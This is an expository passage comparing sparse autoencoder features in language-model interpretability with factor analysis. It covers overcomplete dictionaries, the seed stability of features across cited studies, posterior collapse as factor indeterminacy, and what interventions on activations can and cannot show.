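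The second equation has the form of the factor model, with D in place of the loadings, z in place of the factor scores and the reconstruction error in place of the unique parts. In simple structure, the zeros are in the loadings, so that each test depends on few factors. A sparse autoencoder instead has most of its zeros in the scores, so each input uses few features, although each feature may involve every neuron. Applied to people, this would mean that almost everyone has exactly none of almost every ability. That is absurd for abilities but reasonable for topics, since most sentences have nothing to do with chemistry.

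Sparse scores are also far from normal, the property that allowed Rohe and Zeng to recover factors with varimax. In a dictionary of 16,384 features with 64 active at a time, the average feature is zero for 99.6 per cent of inputs, well above their five-sixths threshold. But their theorem does not apply directly, because it requires fewer factors than measured variables, and a dictionary usually has many more directions than there are neurons.

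A dictionary like this is called overcomplete, and it leaves the scores open even when every direction is known. Take two neurons and three directions: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (.71, .71). The activations (1, 1) have infinitely many codes, including these:

| Strength of d₁ | Strength of d₂ | Strength of d₃ | Directions used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| .5 | .5 | .71 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 1 |

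There are three unknowns and two equations, as in Wilson's count for factor scores. If we require the fewest active directions, only the last row remains. For the activations (2, 1), this rule doesn't give a unique code, because (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1.41) both use two directions. Minimizing the sum of the strengths selects the second, which adds up to 2.41 instead of 3. The choice of sparsity rule can therefore change the code.

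Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, require that no two different codes with at most k active features produce the same activations. This holds when no direction in any set of 2k is a weighted sum of the others. In the plane, it holds for k = 1 but fails for k = 2. They also adapt a theorem that two dictionaries must be identical, apart from the order and scale of their directions, if both meet this condition and exactly reproduce a sufficiently varied set of activations with k active features.

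The theorem explains how sparsity can fix a dictionary, but it gives no guarantee in practice. The number of examples it uses is k times the square of the number of ways to choose k features, which has more than 360 digits for 16,384 features and k = 64. Fewer examples can be enough. Song and colleagues recovered a known dictionary of 16 directions almost perfectly from 50,000 examples, though the formula gives 940,800. But real autoencoders do not reproduce activations exactly, and training can stop short of the best solution.

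Even a unique dictionary may not contain the variables the network uses. Suppose d₁ stands for blue, d₂ for square and d₃ for blue square. The sparsest code for a blue square uses d₃ alone, even if the network handles colour and shape separately. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, point out that three colours and three shapes can be represented by six directions with two active at a time, or by nine directions with one active at a time. The sparsity rule favours the nine if the dictionary has room for them. Similarly, varimax failed on Thurstone's boxes because it favours one factor per measure.

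### Whether the same features come back

If a network has one true set of features and sparse autoencoders find it, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs that differed only in random seed. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with a counterpart in the other, and counted it as shared if the two features' encoder directions had a cosine of at least .7 and their decoder directions did too. Random directions in a space of 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about .04, so chance matches are very unlikely, though directions with a cosine of .7 can still be about 45° apart.

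Of 32,768 features on Pythia-160M, a small language model, 42 per cent were shared. Of about 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent were. Across nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its cosine similarity to its nearest match in another run was only .10.

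Other results were more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training was robust across two seeds, and Song and colleagues obtained an average cosine of .80 between matched TopK features on Pythia-160M. These results contradict Paulo and Belrose less than they seem to, because an average of .80 is compatible with many poor matches. Song and colleagues also used half as many features, analysed a different part of the network and chose the training settings that gave the most consistent features. Agreement depended strongly on how often a feature was active, with an average cosine of .51 for the rarest group and .96 for the most frequent.

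Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on activations from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and measured how often each feature in one run reappeared in the others with a cosine of at least .7. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, while about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent of them. The table compares several versions.

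| Type of autoencoder | Active features | Variance explained | Features in nearly all runs | Features in almost no other run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

The ReLU version was the most consistent but reconstructed the activations least accurately. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU more consistent than TopK, while Song and colleagues found the reverse. Part of the disagreement may come from which features the researchers counted. Many features in Song and colleagues' ReLU autoencoders were hardly ever active, and these lowered the average. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a filter to identify collapsed features when comparing seeds.

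Longer training reduced the share of unstable features, but it levelled off at about 8 per cent. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many of these features are different axes for the same region of activation space. They demonstrated this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 of the true directions were unrelated and another 20 lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time, but a feature from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of other runs. The runs found the plane but divided it differently, just as two analysts can agree on the factor space but disagree about the axes.

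The evidence that this happens in GPT-2 is weaker. The unstable features there occupy the equivalent of about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, and any direction would have around 60 per cent of its squared length inside a random subspace of that size. Better evidence is that a classifier trained to recognise the unstable directions of one run did almost as well on other runs. This suggests that these directions do come from a particular region, although the classifier was far from perfect.

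The features an autoencoder learns also depend on the size of its dictionary. Leask and colleagues compared autoencoders with between 768 and 98,304 features, again trained on GPT-2. When they added features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one, some improved the reconstruction because they captured information the smaller one had missed. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". Others duplicated what the smaller dictionary already contained, sometimes by combining several of its features.

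To see what the combinations were made of, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large one. The second autoencoder described a feature for Albert Einstein in terms of science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. It used an average of four of its 2,304 directions for each feature and explained 55 per cent of the variance in the original directions, so the original features were not just sums of simpler ones. They concluded that no single size of autoencoder gives a complete list of indivisible features, and that users should choose a size to suit their task. A psychologist faces a similar choice between a few broad abilities and many narrow ones, but can at least ask whether a higher-order factor connects the two descriptions.

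If there is one correct dictionary, runs that recover it will agree, but agreement doesn't prove that they recovered it. All 96 runs used the same rule, and that rule could have led them all to "blue square". Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their analysis on a version of GPT-2 with random weights and found few stable features, so the stability in the trained model reflects something that the model learned. Automatically written explanations of the random model's features could still score well, so a plausible name is poor evidence that a feature matters.

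### Posterior collapse and factor scores

A variational autoencoder sometimes gives every input the same distribution over a latent variable, the prior, so the variable carries no information about the input. Researchers call this posterior collapse and have blamed it on the approximations used in training, poor optimisation and decoders flexible enough to do without latent variables. Peeters argues that collapse is factor indeterminacy, and so comes from the model itself rather than from how it is trained.

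He starts from the factor model, which he treats as a simple linear autoencoder whose posterior can be calculated exactly. With one factor, the posterior variance is 1 − ρ², and the posterior means vary across people with variance ρ². As ρ² falls towards zero, everyone's posterior approaches the prior, with mean 0 and variance 1. Peeters expects deep generative models to be especially vulnerable to this because each higher layer usually has to be inferred from fewer variables, as with higher-order factors. He recommends a single generative layer with very many observed variables, followed by layers that compute their values directly from it.

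The algebra is right, but it shows only that complete collapse is the extreme case of score indeterminacy. A factor can be indeterminate without collapsing. In Example A, the posterior variance is .26 and the estimates differ a good deal between people, so the factor has not collapsed, yet two versions of it can correlate as little as .48.

*Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (2023) partly supports Peeters. In a linear model with two latent variables and five observed ones, it shows that one latent variable can collapse even when nothing is approximated and optimisation finds the best-fitting parameters. A latent variable in a linear model collapses when its loadings are zero, which means that the model has more latent variables than the data need. But Peeters's assumptions exclude this case, because he requires the number of factors to be minimal and no column of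 loadings to be redundant.

The choice of axes also affects whether a variable appears to have collapsed in this example. Suppose that the useful variable has a ρ² of .90 and the collapsed one has a ρ² of 0. If we rotate the axes by 45°, the fit stays the same, but each variable now has a ρ² of .45, so we are moderately uncertain about both and neither has collapsed.

Score indeterminacy explains why collapse can occur without bad training, but it does not explain the collapse that flexible decoders cause. Suppose a model of Example A can predict the second test from the first, the third from the first two, and the fourth from the first three. It can reproduce all six correlations without any latent variable, so a latent variable added to it may have no effect and keep its prior distribution. The data still contain information about a factor, since the ordinary factor model would give one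 with a ρ² of .74 from the same four tests. Adding more tests, which is Peeters's remedy for indeterminacy, would not help, because the same kind of model could predict those tests from one another too.

### What a network allows that a person does not

A psychologist cannot observe a factor, but a researcher can record all of a network's activations for as many inputs as she likes. In a trained sparse autoencoder, a feature's strength is an exact function of those activations. The feature is therefore a nonlinear component, and each input has exactly one score on it, whereas different sets of factor scores can fit the same factor model equally well.

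The uncertainty is about which component to choose. Training with two different seeds can give two different features. Each has exact scores, but the scores don't show which feature the network uses, if it uses either. The autoencoders in the table also leave 10 to 17 per cent of the variance unexplained. Unlike the unique parts in the factor model, this remainder may contain structure that later layers depend on.

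The data also come from a single system. Factors usually describe differences between people, but a feature describes how one network responds to different inputs, which is more like testing one person thousands of times. Factors of benchmark scores describe differences between language models, so they don't have this advantage.

Above all, a researcher can change an activation and see whether the output changes. This can distinguish a variable the network uses from one that merely correlates with it. Suppose two neurons respond to chemistry, but later layers use only the first. The two neurons would have similar loadings on a chemistry factor, but only changes to the first would affect the output. A psychologist has no comparable way to raise one person's general ability without changing anything else.

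Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether unstable features matter by removing features from the autoencoder's reconstruction, putting the result back into GPT-2 and measuring how well the model then predicted the next word or word fragment. Removing many unstable features made little difference, whereas removing a quarter as many stable ones clearly worsened its predictions. They removed more unstable features because those were active less often. Users of autoencoders can therefore worry less about features that fail to reappear, at least individually.

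But the result of removing a feature depends on the dictionary. If the code for the earlier activations (1, 1) is (1, 1, 0), removing "blue" leaves (0, 1). If the code is (0, 0, 1.41), "blue" is not active, so removing it changes nothing. Both experiments are correct, but they seem to support opposite conclusions about whether the network is using the colour.

Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by describing an intervention as a change in the activations themselves. Adding 1.41 along d₃ is then the same as adding 1 along both d₁ and d₂, so the output changes in the same way under either description. If everything after the intervention is linear, the effect of any change is the sum of the effects of its parts, whichever axes are used to divide it, so researchers cannot use interventions to favor one set of axes over another.

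Nonlinear layers can give a reason to prefer one description over another. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1.5). Blue or square alone leaves it at zero, but the two together raise it to .5. An experimenter who tried all three changes would have good reason to say the network detects blue squares. The same layer could contain another neuron that computes ReLU(h₁ − .5), which responds to blue whatever the shape. Both features would then be part of the network's computation, and no further experiment would show that only one of them was real.

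An intervention can also create activations that no ordinary input produces. If a researcher sets the strength of d₃ to 10 when it never exceeds 2 in normal use, the output may change for reasons unrelated to blue squares. And a successful intervention does not rule out rival accounts of how the network reaches its answer. Song and colleagues cite findings that several incompatible explanations can fit the same behaviour of one model, although they think researchers can still achieve enough consistency for features to be scientifically useful.
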